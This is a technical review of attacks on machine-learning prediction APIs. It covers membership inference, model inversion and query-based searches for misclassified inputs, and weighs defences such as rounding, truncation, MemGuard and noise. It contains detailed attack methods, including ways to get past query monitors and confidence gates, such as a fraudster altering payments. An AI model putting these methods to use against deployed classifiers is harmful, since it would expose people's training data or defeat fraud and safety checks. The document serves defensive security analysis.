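More elaborate attacks don't always extract more information. In *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (October 2026) tested a common theory that models remember the fine detail of their training images. If so, blurring should reduce the model's confidence more for training images than for other images. They blurred each image in steps by filtering out its high frequencies, recorded the probability of the original label at each step, and scored the decline in several ways.

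They used two CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was trained normally on 50,000 images and had an accuracy of 97.2% on training images and 91.7% on new ones. The other was trained on only 5,000 images and was badly overfitted, with an accuracy of 100% on training images and 54.9% on new ones.

| Score | AUROC, normal model | AUROC, overfitted model | Members found at 1% false positives, normal | Members found at 1% false positives, overfitted |
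|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.537 | 0.943 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Best blurring score | 0.513 | 0.735 | 1.0% | 6.5% |

None of the 1,206 scores tested had a higher AUROC than the plain threshold on either model. On the overfitted model, blurring at first widened the gap between the average confidence for members and non-members, from 0.216 to 0.294 after three steps. But the confidence values within each group spread out even faster, so the groups overlapped more and the AUROC of the confidence fell from 0.943 to 0.789.

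The blurring score found more members of the overfitted model's training data at a false positive rate of 1%, but Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki don't consider this a reason to prefer it, because with 1,000 non-members the figure depends on ten false alarms. The study also compared blurring only with attacks that need no shadow models, so its results aren't evidence against LiRA. The results for the normal model may matter more to an operator. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, and the threshold found 0.9% of members while flagging 1% of non-members.

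### How serious is the threat?

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, March 2026) argues that researchers have exaggerated the danger. It sets conditions that an attack must meet to be a real threat and applies them to 13 well-known attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. The table gives the results for the four conditions that concern the attack and its target. The totals differ because some papers left out the necessary figures.

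| Condition | Requirement | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| The target isn't overfitted | Training accuracy at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of 37 combinations |
| The target is good enough to use | Test accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of 50 combinations |
| The attack is reliable | Precision of at least 95% when 10% of records are members | 16 of 61 combinations |
| The attack is affordable | Few or no extra models and queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

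No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. LiRA was reliable on CIFAR-10, but it needed too many shadow models, and the target model's accuracy was 90%, compared with 99.5% for the best known classifier.

A fifth condition is how much of the population the training set covers. Jebreel and colleagues point out that if it covers only part of the population, several people may match what the attacker knows, so any one of them can plausibly deny having been in it. If it covers everyone, as a census does, the attacker learns nothing from finding out that someone was in it. They conclude that noise and other defences that make a model less accurate are often not worth using, especially in medicine, where losing one percentage point of accuracy can matter.

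These are good reasons to doubt the highest published success rates, but the review doesn't show that deployed models are safe. Many of the attacks failed its conditions because researchers had tested them on poor models, so we don't know how they would do on better ones. The limit on computation is also strict. An attack exceeds it by using two or more extra models, even if each takes minutes to train and the attacker can use them to test thousands of people. Deniability offers little protection to someone whose medical record is too detailed to match anyone else's. Jebreel and colleagues accept that merely being in the training data of, say, an addiction treatment programme can be sensitive.

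Their case is strongest for large, well-trained models. They cite a retest in which LiRA's success fell sharply when the target models had standard protection against overfitting and few of the candidate records were in the training data. In the same retest, the attack also flagged different records from one run to the next. The models most at risk are those trained on small, sensitive datasets without a check for overfitting. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. Operators can calculate this ratio as a quick check without running an attack.

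### Membership from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can start by guessing that every record the classifier gets wrong is a non-member. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the accuracy of this guess is

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

For Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki's overfitted model, that is 73%. The guess can't distinguish between records that the classifier gets right.

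In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) use only predicted labels to infer whether a record was in the training data, by measuring how much they can change the record before its label changes. In logistic regression, this gives the same information as the probability, because an input's distance from the boundary between the classes is its log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector. The two-feature classifier from the section on model copying has weights of 2 and −1, so its weight vector has length √5, or about 2.24. An input with a probability of 0.924 has log-odds of 2.5 and is therefore 1.12 from the boundary. Deep networks don't follow this formula, but a label that stays the same after large changes still suggests high confidence.

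They tried three ways of measuring a label's robustness:

- **Shifts and rotations.** The attacker moves or turns an image slightly and counts how often the label stays correct. This can take as few as three queries.
- **Random noise.** The attacker adds noise to many copies of the record and counts the correct labels. This also works on tables of data.
- **Distance to the boundary.** The attacker starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary to find the point closest to the record.

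The table compares the attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. The label-only figure for CIFAR-100 comes from the attack that measures distance to the boundary, while those for the other tasks come from the random-noise attack, which used 10,000 queries per record.

| Task | Guessing from mistakes | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
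| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The attack that uses probabilities needs one query per record. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match it, which would have cost about 25 cents at the prices of the time. With fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attacks were still four percentage points better than guessing from whether the classifier labels a record correctly. Limiting queries per account would probably not help much, since an attacker can open several accounts.

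Defences that alter only the probabilities can fail against attacks that use only the label. MemGuard, which adds noise to the probabilities but leaves the label unchanged, reduced the accuracy of the attack that uses probabilities to 50% on most of these tasks but had no effect on the label-only attacks.

Training on shifted copies of each image, a common way to reduce overfitting, raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the attack that uses probabilities. But the classifier also learned to recognise the shifted copies, and the attack that uses shifts became more accurate than the probability attack had been on the classifier trained without them.

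Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately used small training sets and overfitted models, as earlier researchers had, and they measured average accuracy. Identifying members from labels alone is harder when few non-members can be wrongly flagged. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a single-query label-only attack, reports that earlier label-only attacks usually need many queries and find few members at low false positive rates. Label-only access may therefore protect people better than the table suggests.

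### Model inversion

Model inversion tries to reconstruct what the inputs of a class look like, whereas membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated model inversion on face recognition classifiers in which each class was one person. Their attack started from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changed it to raise the probability the classifier returned for a chosen person's name. The final images were often recognisable as that person.

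Model inversion finds features typical of a class, not a particular training example. When Shokri and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the images it produced for classes such as "horse" and "truck" were unrecognisable and didn't match any training image. At best, they vaguely resembled an average of the class. Inversion is therefore mainly a risk when all the examples in a class come from one person.

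Model inversion is still possible when a classifier returns only labels. In 2022, Kahla and colleagues attacked face classifiers using an image generator trained on public photographs. Their attack generates a face that the classifier labels as the chosen person, then checks the labels of many similar faces. It moves away from the faces that get a different label and towards the middle of the person's class. As in label-only membership inference, the attack treats a label that stays the same under larger changes as a sign of higher probability.

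### Can calibration make membership easier to infer?

A classifier that is overconfident about everything gives non-members the same high probabilities as members of the training data, so anyone using a threshold to identify members gets false positives. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2021) argues that overconfidence is therefore a natural defence, and that calibrating a model can weaken that defence.

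In one study, a network was trained to recognise dog breeds from 8,232 photographs. An attack that used a threshold on the top probability wrongly flagged 39% of new dog photographs as training data. The wrongly flagged photographs had an average top probability of 0.9985, compared with 0.758 for the new photographs it correctly rejected. When the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, the attacks also wrongly flagged more than a third of the images in another collection of similar photographs.

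Hintersdorf and colleagues then tried two ways of calibrating the network and two possible defences. The calibration methods were label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 1, and a Laplace approximation, which lowers extreme probabilities by treating the last layer's weights as uncertain. The defences were a temperature of 10, which is far too high for good calibration, and a stronger penalty on large weights.

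| Version | Test accuracy | ECE | Attack AUROC | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7% | 25.1% | 0.781 | 39.0% |
| Label smoothing | 64.7% | 5.8% | 0.856 | 24.0% |
| Laplace approximation | 59.6% | 5.6% | 0.782 | 38.7% |
| Temperature of 10 | 59.7% | 51.0% | 0.698 | 36.9% |
| Weight penalty | 48.2% | 11.9% | 0.618 | 39.2% |

Label smoothing made the network more accurate and better calibrated, but also easier to attack. It lowered the probabilities returned for new photographs more than those for training photographs, so the two sets of probabilities overlapped less. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between calibration and privacy.

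The paper's own figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that the risk comes from label smoothing in particular. The Laplace approximation calibrated the network just as well as label smoothing but didn't help the attacker. The weight penalty halved the calibration error and made the attack much less successful, although it also lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Each version was trained only once.

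Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a deployed classifier, is less of a problem for an attacker. A temperature of 10 reduced the AUROC of the attack on the top probability, because changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by that probability. An attack that used the top three probabilities did about as well after scaling (AUROC 0.796) as before (0.783). An attacker who knows the temperature and sees the full probability vector with enough decimal places can undo the scaling.

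A later analysis seems to contradict Hintersdorf and colleagues. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, found that an attacker's advantage grows as a model becomes more overconfident. They measure overconfidence as

Δ = (average p for members − true probability) / true probability

If the correct class has a true probability of 0.50 and Δ is 0.2, models that trained on the record give that class an average probability of 0.60. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, models that didn't train on the record average 0.50 whatever the value of Δ. A larger Δ therefore widens the gap between the two averages and makes the attack easier.

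The two studies differ in where the overconfidence occurs. Zhu and colleagues vary it only for members, the examples used in training. Hintersdorf and colleagues' standard network was also overconfident about non-members, which made the two groups hard to tell apart. An attack succeeds when members and non-members get different probabilities. The usual calibration error can't show this difference because evaluators measure that error only on new data.

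Zhu and colleagues also compared different kinds of API output. The full vector of probabilities gave the attacker the largest advantage, the probability of the correct class alone gave less, and a list of the classes above a threshold gave the least. In theory, the full vector's extra advantage can grow with the number of classes. But in Hintersdorf and colleagues' tests on the standard network, the second and third probabilities added almost nothing to the first.

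An operator who changes a classifier's training to improve its calibration should compare its probabilities on training records and new records before and after the change. If the probabilities for the two groups differ more after the change, an attacker can more easily tell which records were used in training, even if the calibration error has fallen.

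## How do returned probabilities help an attacker find inputs that are misclassified?

An attacker can use returned probabilities to see whether a small change to an input has brought the classifier closer to a mistake. With labels alone, the attacker sees no difference until the label changes. In 2018, one attack on an image classifier took more than 200 times as many queries with labels alone as with probabilities. The best label-only attacks of 2026 typically need a few dozen queries when any wrong label will do, so withholding probabilities now protects a classifier much less. It also has no effect on misleading inputs that an attacker prepares on a different model.

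### What a small change reveals

The two-feature classifier from the section on model copying has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. It gives the input (1, 0) a probability of 0.924 for "yes". Suppose an attacker wants the answer "no" and can alter both features, but doesn't know the weights.

The attacker can change the input slightly in a random direction, u, and see how a score, J, responds. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, write the resulting estimate as

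g = [J(x + μu) − J(x)] / μ × u

where x is the input and μ is a small number. The result, g, is a rough estimate of the score's gradient, and averaging over several directions improves it. In the table, J is the log-odds of "yes" and μ is 0.1.

| Direction u | Features sent | Probability returned | Log-odds | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0.924 | 2.5 | |
| 1, 1 | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.931 | 2.6 | 1, 1 |
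| 1, −1 | 1.1, −0.1 | 0.943 | 2.8 | 3, −3 |

The two estimates average to (2, −1), which are the classifier's weights. The attacker therefore knows to lower the first feature and raise the second. Changing each by 0.9 gives the input (0.1, 0.9), which has log-odds of −0.2 and is labelled "no". With label-only access, all three answers in the table would have been "yes", and the attacker would not know whether to raise or lower each feature.

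A deep network's gradient varies from one input to the next, so the attacker has to estimate it again after every step. Earlier attacks changed one pixel at a time, which is slow for an image with more than 200,000 pixel values. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) changed all the values at once in random directions, which took 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries.

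Even tiny probabilities can guide an attacker's search. If a change raises the runner-up's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the top probability hardly moves, but the natural logarithm of the runner-up's probability rises by 0.69. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, found that using logarithms reduced their attack's average number of queries from 579 to 107 on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

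### One classifier, three kinds of answer

Ilyas and colleagues attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 with three kinds of access. They tried to make it assign each photograph a randomly chosen wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 of 255 brightness levels).

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All the probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
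| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the API returns only the top class, its response for the original photograph doesn't include the class the attacker wants. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the wanted class and gradually blends in the original. If the API returns only labels, without probabilities, the attacker also needs a substitute for the score. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to many copies of the image and counted how many kept the wanted label, so each score required many queries.

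One commercial image classifier reportedly cost $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, a typical attack would have cost about $28 if the attacker could see all the probabilities and $6,500 if the attacker could see only the labels.

### Searching without a gradient

An attacker with probabilities doesn't have to estimate a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search:

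1. Cover the image with faint vertical stripes in random colours.
2. Pick a random square and shift its colours as far as the limit allows.
3. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the right class's score and the highest score of any other class. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, gradually using smaller squares, until the label changes.

With the same limit of 0.05, Square Attack had a failure rate of 0.0% on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, with a median of 11 queries and an average of 73. Any wrong label counted as a success, which made the task much easier than the one Ilyas and colleagues set. On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone made it misclassify at least half of the photographs.

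*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first effective label-only attack for classifiers of this size. The Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the classifier labels differently from the photograph, then takes random steps towards the photograph and undoes any step that restores the right label. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for two attacks with full access to the network. The search was slower with only labels, but the final images were about as close to the originals.

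*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the steps that the Boundary Attack discards. The attack finds a point on the boundary, tries many small random changes there, and notes which ones give a wrong label. Adding up those changes and subtracting the rest gives an estimate of the gradient's direction. The table shows the median size of the largest change to any pixel value, for ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network.

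| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

HopSkipJumpAttack needed just over 1,000 queries to bring half of the photographs within the 0.05 limit. Square Attack needed 11, but the two results come from separate studies.

### How much the gap has narrowed

Later label-only attacks use queries more efficiently. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by testing both at the same distance from the photograph. If only one changes the label, the attack chooses that direction, so it doesn't have to locate the boundary exactly.

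*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also improved the starting point. Its attack calculates a pattern from the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail, without using any queries. This pattern usually lies much closer to the boundary than random noise, and the attack then refines it block by block. The table compares attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, where any wrong label counts as a success. The medians cover successful attacks only.

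| Attack | Access | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (2019) | Probabilities | 100% within 10,000 queries | 11 |
| ADBA (2024) | Labels | 93.5% within 1,000 queries | 97 |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Labels | 97.5% within 1,000 queries | 36 |

On this network, an attacker who sees only labels now needs about three times as many queries as one who sees probabilities, down from about a hundred times as many in 2019. Liu and colleagues tested 200 photographs, and the success rates they report for older attacks may be too low. They report that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 21% of photographs within 5,000 queries, while Chen and colleagues' own figures imply more than half.

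Score-based attacks have improved less. Krone and colleagues' new attack needed a median of 79 queries on a vision transformer, compared with 102 for Square Attack, but on Inception-v3 it needed 66, compared with 31 for Square Attack. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) reports a fairly small gap between label-only attacks and attacks with partial access on models that classify and describe images.

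Withholding probabilities may still slow down an attacker who needs one particular label. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's median change was 0.329 when the attack had to produce a specific wrong label, compared with 0.057 when any wrong label was enough. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their starting pattern isn't designed to lead to a particular class. This difficulty doesn't protect a fraud classifier with two classes, because the only wrong label for a fraudulent payment is the one the fraudster wants.

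### Searching past a confidence gate

A label-only attack that looks for the smallest change ends up at the decision boundary, where a confidence gate would catch the input. But the attacker may be able to tell whether the gate accepted an input, for example by seeing whether a payment went through.

Brendel and colleagues note that the Boundary Attack works with almost any yes-or-no test, including a threshold on a confidence score, if the attacker has one input that already passes. A fraudster could start from an approved payment and search along the boundary between "approved" and "sent to review". The threshold would force the fraudster to alter the record more, but the fraudster would still learn from each decision which changes go too far.

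### Inputs prepared on another model

An attacker can also search for a misclassified input on a model whose probabilities and gradients are all visible, and send only the finished input to the target. That model could be a public one or a surrogate made from the target's answers. The attack works because of transfer. *BlackboxBench* (2023) describes how inputs that mislead one model can mislead another that does the same task, even if their designs are very different. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) reports that researchers have often seen this in networks trained on similar data.

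Suppose the attacker has a surrogate of the two-feature classifier with weights of 2 and −1.5 and a bias of 0.3. Lowering the first feature by 0.7 and raising the second by the same amount takes the surrogate's log-odds from 2.3 to −0.15, so its label becomes "no". The same change takes the original's log-odds only from 2.5 to 0.4, so its label stays "yes". Changing each feature by 0.9 instead makes both labels "no", so the surrogate gives a direction that works on the original, but the original needs a larger change.

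Transferring inputs from another model is less reliable than searching for them on the target itself. In a simple three-class example in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), transferred inputs fooled the target in 29 of 100 trials. Ilyas and colleagues note that transfer often fails when the attacker wants a particular label, and Liu and colleagues warn that it becomes much weaker when the two networks have different designs. But Brendel and colleagues cite an experiment in which images made to fool several models at once succeeded against the target up to 100% of the time.

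An input made to fool another model can also fool the target on the first query, so neither withholding probabilities nor limiting queries prevents this attack. Training the target on images made to fool other models can help. Brendel and colleagues report that this defense worked against nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition.

### Hiding the signal or removing the weakness

Withholding or falsifying probabilities makes misclassified inputs harder to find but doesn't reduce their number. Dashtbani and colleagues say their defence, random logit scaling, doesn't work against label-only attacks because it leaves the labels unchanged.

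*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found a similar problem in defences meant to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine defences it examined, all from one machine learning conference, relied on making the gradient hard to use. Some included a step that had no useful gradient, some added randomness, and others used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

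The researchers replaced the awkward steps with smooth approximations, averaged over the randomness, or reformulated the calculation. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Without additional protection, the six were between 0% and 9% accurate under attack.

Score-based search can also work when a defence hides the model's gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier defended with clean logit pairing. Its accuracy was 62.4% under a single run of a standard gradient attack, but 6.1% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

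The other two defences that Athalye and colleagues examined used adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. For each training example, the developer finds a small change that greatly increases the loss, then adjusts the weights so that the altered example gets the right label. The better of the two was still 47% accurate on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 0.031.

Krone and colleagues tested a newer adversarially trained network with the same limit. Their score-based attack made it misclassify 18% of 100 images that it had originally classified correctly, compared with 100% for an ordinary network. A strong attack with full access to the gradients also succeeded on 18%. On another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues' label-only attack succeeded on 21% to 23% of images within 1,000 queries. Success rates on these networks depended little on what the attacker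 could see.

Dashtbani and colleagues note that adversarial training requires a lot of computation and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. Athalye and colleagues say that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

### What a higher query cost is worth

Operators who withhold probabilities can argue that every additional query takes time, costs the attacker money, and gives a monitor another chance to notice the attack. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's image service. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours and 11,550 take about six minutes, but 36 take just over a second.

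Lower prices have also weakened this defence. At 10 cents per million tokens, 2.7 million text queries of 100 tokens each would cost $27.

Monitoring can stop an attack much sooner than a rate limit. Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight, a monitor that fingerprints each query and raises an alarm when too many fingerprints match. It caught 95% to 100% of the attempts by six earlier label-only attacks, on average within 11 queries. It did not detect a version of Liu and colleagues' own attack.

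A monitor that always raised an alarm after about ten queries would be too late for many attacks. Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on about half of the photographs by its 11th query. One version of Liu and colleagues' attack, which used only labels, succeeded on 37% within ten queries. Withholding probabilities would therefore have stopped some of these attacks, but not most.

The extra queries matter most when an attacker needs a new search for every success, like a fraudster who has to alter each payment separately. They matter much less to the spammer in the earlier example, who needs only one message that the filter gets wrong.

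## What do rounding, truncation and added noise protect?

Rounding, truncation and added noise slow some attacks, but attackers can usually get around them. To reveal less than a full probability vector but more than a bare label, a provider can round the probabilities, replace them with coarse bands such as "high", return only the top few classes, or add noise. An attacker can often recover the hidden detail by sending more queries, or can ignore the numbers and use only the labels. Noise strong enough to hinder a determined attacker also makes the probabilities much less useful to honest callers, and some kinds of noise also change the labels.

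### Fewer decimal places

The two-feature classifier from the section on model copying has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. An attacker can calculate all three numbers from three exact probabilities. The table shows the same attack when the API rounds each probability to one decimal place.

| Features sent | Exact probability | Probability returned | Log-odds of returned value | Attacker's estimate |
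|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.622 | 0.6 | 0.41 | b = 0.41 |
| 1, 0 | 0.924 | 0.9 | 2.20 | w₁ = 1.79 |
| 0, 1 | 0.378 | 0.4 | −0.41 | w₂ = −0.81 |

The copy gives most inputs the same label as the original, even though its three estimates are 10% to 19% too small. A label depends only on which side of the boundary an input falls. Because the estimates are all too small by similar proportions, the copy's boundary differs in direction from the original's by only about two degrees.

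An attacker can remove the remaining error with more queries. If the attacker keeps the second feature at 0 and raises the first, the rounded probability switches from 0.6 to 0.7 when the first feature is about 0.06, and from 0.9 to 1.0 when it is about 1.22. The exact probabilities at these points are 0.65 and 0.95, which correspond to log-odds of 0.62 and 2.94, so the first feature's weight is (2.94 − 0.62) / (1.22 − 0.06) = 2.0. Finding each switch by repeated halving takes about ten queries. Three switches are enough to copy this classifier accurately, so rounding raises the number of queries needed from three to about 30.

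Tramèr and colleagues measured how rounding affected their own attacks. In 2016, BigML returned probabilities to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits. Rounding to four or five places didn't affect the copying of softmax regression models. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries.

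Decision trees were easier to protect, because the attack uses confidence values to tell leaves apart and rounding can give two leaves the same value. Rounding to three or four decimal places made the attack much less effective on most of the trees. On two trees, its performance did not drop until the researchers rounded to two places.

Rounding does little against membership inference. In *Use the Spear as a Shield* (2020), rounding to three decimal places had no effect on an attack, and rounding to two weakened it only slightly. An attacker who flags every record with a returned probability above 0.99 as training data needs only two decimal places.

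A search for misclassified inputs relies on small differences in probability, so rounding can interfere with it more. In the earlier example, two small changes to an input moved its probability from 0.924 to 0.931 and 0.943. With two decimal places the attacker still sees 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, but with one decimal place all three round to 0.9. The attacker then has to try larger changes or use a label-only method.

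Honest callers lose little from rounding to two decimal places unless they need a very high threshold. The API returns 1.00 for every probability of 0.995 or more, so a caller can't apply the threshold of 0.997 from Parikh's example. Under Chow's rule, callers need a threshold above 0.995 when an error costs more than 200 times as much as a review.

### Coarse bands

A provider could replace the number with a word, such as "low" for probabilities below 0.80, "medium" up to 0.95 and "high" above that. This is rounding with fewer, wider steps, and an attacker can undo it the same way. The edge between "medium" and "high" is the set of inputs whose probability is exactly 0.95, and the attacker can find points on it by repeated halving. If the provider publishes the cutoffs, as callers would probably want, each point gives the attacker an exact equation.

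The closest published test is in *FaceLeaks* (2020), though it used numbers rather than words. The paper describes attacks that used the outputs of three face-analysis services to infer facts about the services' training data. Rounding every output to one significant figure left the attacks' AUROCs unchanged at 0.70, 0.68 and 0.62. The attacks were only moderately successful even without rounding, but they evidently didn't depend on fine detail in the outputs.

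Bands can cost callers more than rounding does, because the provider chooses where the edges go. If a review costs a caller $2 and an error costs it $20, acting on an answer is cheaper on average than reviewing it when the answer's probability is above 0.90. With bands, the caller can only choose whether to act on "high" answers alone or on "medium" ones too. If it acts on "high" answers alone, and 1,000 "medium" answers have a probability of 0.93, it spends $2,000 reviewing them, when acting on them would cost an average of $1,400 in errors. A caller with labelled examples can still measure how often the answers in each band are right, but it can't move the edges.

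### Only the top few classes

Truncation hides nothing if the caller can work out the missing probabilities from the ones returned, as when a yes/no classifier returns only its top probability or a three-class classifier returns only its top two.

When a classifier has more than two classes, returning only the top probability hides information from an attacker. If an API returns only "billing 0.84", someone training a surrogate can spread the other 0.16 evenly over the remaining classes. This is closer to the original model's output than treating "billing" as certain, but it doesn't teach the surrogate which mistakes are most likely. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, finding an input that gets a particular wrong label took about four times as many queries with the top probability alone as with the full vector.

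Truncation mostly doesn't prevent membership inference. A 2021 survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, cites an attack that did about as well with part of the probability vector as with all of it. Truncation gave more protection against the attack in *FaceLeaks*, which did little better than random guessing when a face recognition service returned only one class, because it relied on the probabilities of the wrong classes. A simpler attack needs only the probability of the correct class, which it compares with a threshold. For training records, the correct class is usually the top one, so truncation usually leaves its probability in the output.

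Truncation prevents callers from recalibrating exactly. Suppose an API returns only the top probability, 0.79, and the caller has found that the right temperature is 2. The corrected value is 0.66 if one other class holds all the remaining probability and 0.58 if two classes share it equally, but the caller can't tell which applies. Truncation also prevents calculations that treat some errors as worse than others, since these need a probability for each possible error.

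### MemGuard

A more targeted defence changes the probabilities in whatever way most confuses an attacker. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, start from the fact that the attack model in many membership attacks is itself a classifier, so adversarial examples can mislead it. MemGuard turns each returned vector into such an example:

1. The provider trains its own membership classifier on the target's answers to training records and to other records.
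2. For each new answer, it searches for the smallest change that makes this classifier give "member" a probability of 0.5. The change must keep the same label on top, and the numbers must still be probabilities that sum to one.
3. It applies the change with probability ε/d, or always if d is smaller than ε. Here d is the size of the change, added up over all classes, and ε is the average distortion that the provider will accept.

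Suppose the smallest suitable change turns the customer-service answer from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 into 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The three probabilities move by a total of about 0.49, so with an ε of 0.25 MemGuard would make this change about half the time.

MemGuard calculates its random number from the input, so the same record always gets the same answer. If it drew a new number for each query, an attacker could send the same record many times and work out from the frequencies of the two answers which was the true one. MemGuard rounds the input's features before calculating the number, which stops an attacker from getting a new draw by changing the record very slightly.

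Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on classifiers of people's movements, hospital stays and tissue images. On the movement data, the best attack was 81.1% accurate without the defence, but with an average distortion of about 0.8, none of the attacks they tried did better than guessing. No labels changed, but a distortion of 0.8 means moving 0.4 of the probability from some classes to others. That could turn a 0.98 into a 0.58, so a caller's confidence threshold would be of little use.

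### Simple attacks on MemGuard

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) repeated the test on two of these datasets with simpler attacks. The table shows the attacks' accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | Movements, undefended | Movements, MemGuard | Hospital stays, undefended | Hospital stays, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack tried by Jia and colleagues | 81.1% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 50.3% |
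| Treat every mistake as a non-member | 68.7% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Threshold on the correct class, set for each class | 76.3% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 74.1% |

MemGuard can't affect the attack in the second row, which uses only the predicted label. The classifiers were right on all or nearly all of their training records but on only 61% and 52% of new ones, so a mistake was strong evidence that a record was new. MemGuard's membership classifier uses only the probabilities, but an attacker usually also knows the record's correct label. The threshold attack uses that label, and the attacker sets its thresholds on shadow models that have the same defence. MemGuard reduced this attack's accuracy by only five to seven percentage points.

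The original evaluation missed this because the attacker didn't know about the defence in four of its six attacks. The other two attacks adjusted for noise in general but didn't use MemGuard's exact method.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defence "confidence masking". They argue that a defence that claims to protect an API that returns probabilities must also withstand label-only attacks, because the API also reveals the label. As described earlier, MemGuard did not affect their label-only attacks. In their tests, only a strong penalty on large weights and differential privacy meaningfully reduced leakage, including for unusual records. Both act during training. Differential privacy adds noise to training to limit how much any single record can change the model.

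*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* later reached a similar conclusion after testing five practical defences with attacks adapted to each one and aimed at the most vulnerable records. None gave effective protection, and differentially private training did better than all of them at similar accuracy.

### Noise on classifiers of insecure code

Liao, Keung and colleagues tested a simpler kind of noise in *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (December 2025). Their classifiers read a C or C++ function and predict whether it contains a security flaw. Companies may train such models on private code, so membership in the training data can be sensitive.

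The defence chooses the label from the original logits, then adds Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow a bell curve) to the logits and the loss before returning them. Without a defence, the strongest attack on CodeBERT, one of the three classifiers, used the logits, the top probability and the loss, and had an AUROC of 0.995. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 reduced this to 0.62, compared with 0.78 for MemGuard.

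The result is weak evidence about ordinary prediction APIs. Attacks that used only the top probability or only the logits were close to guessing even without a defence, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52. Nearly all the leakage appeared when the attacker also had the loss. The median reported loss for CodeBERT was above 6.6, which would mean a probability of about 0.001 for the correct class, but a two-class model that is right on most functions must have a median loss below 0.69. The recorded losses therefore seem to measure something other than the usual −ln p, and an outside attacker might not be able to obtain them.

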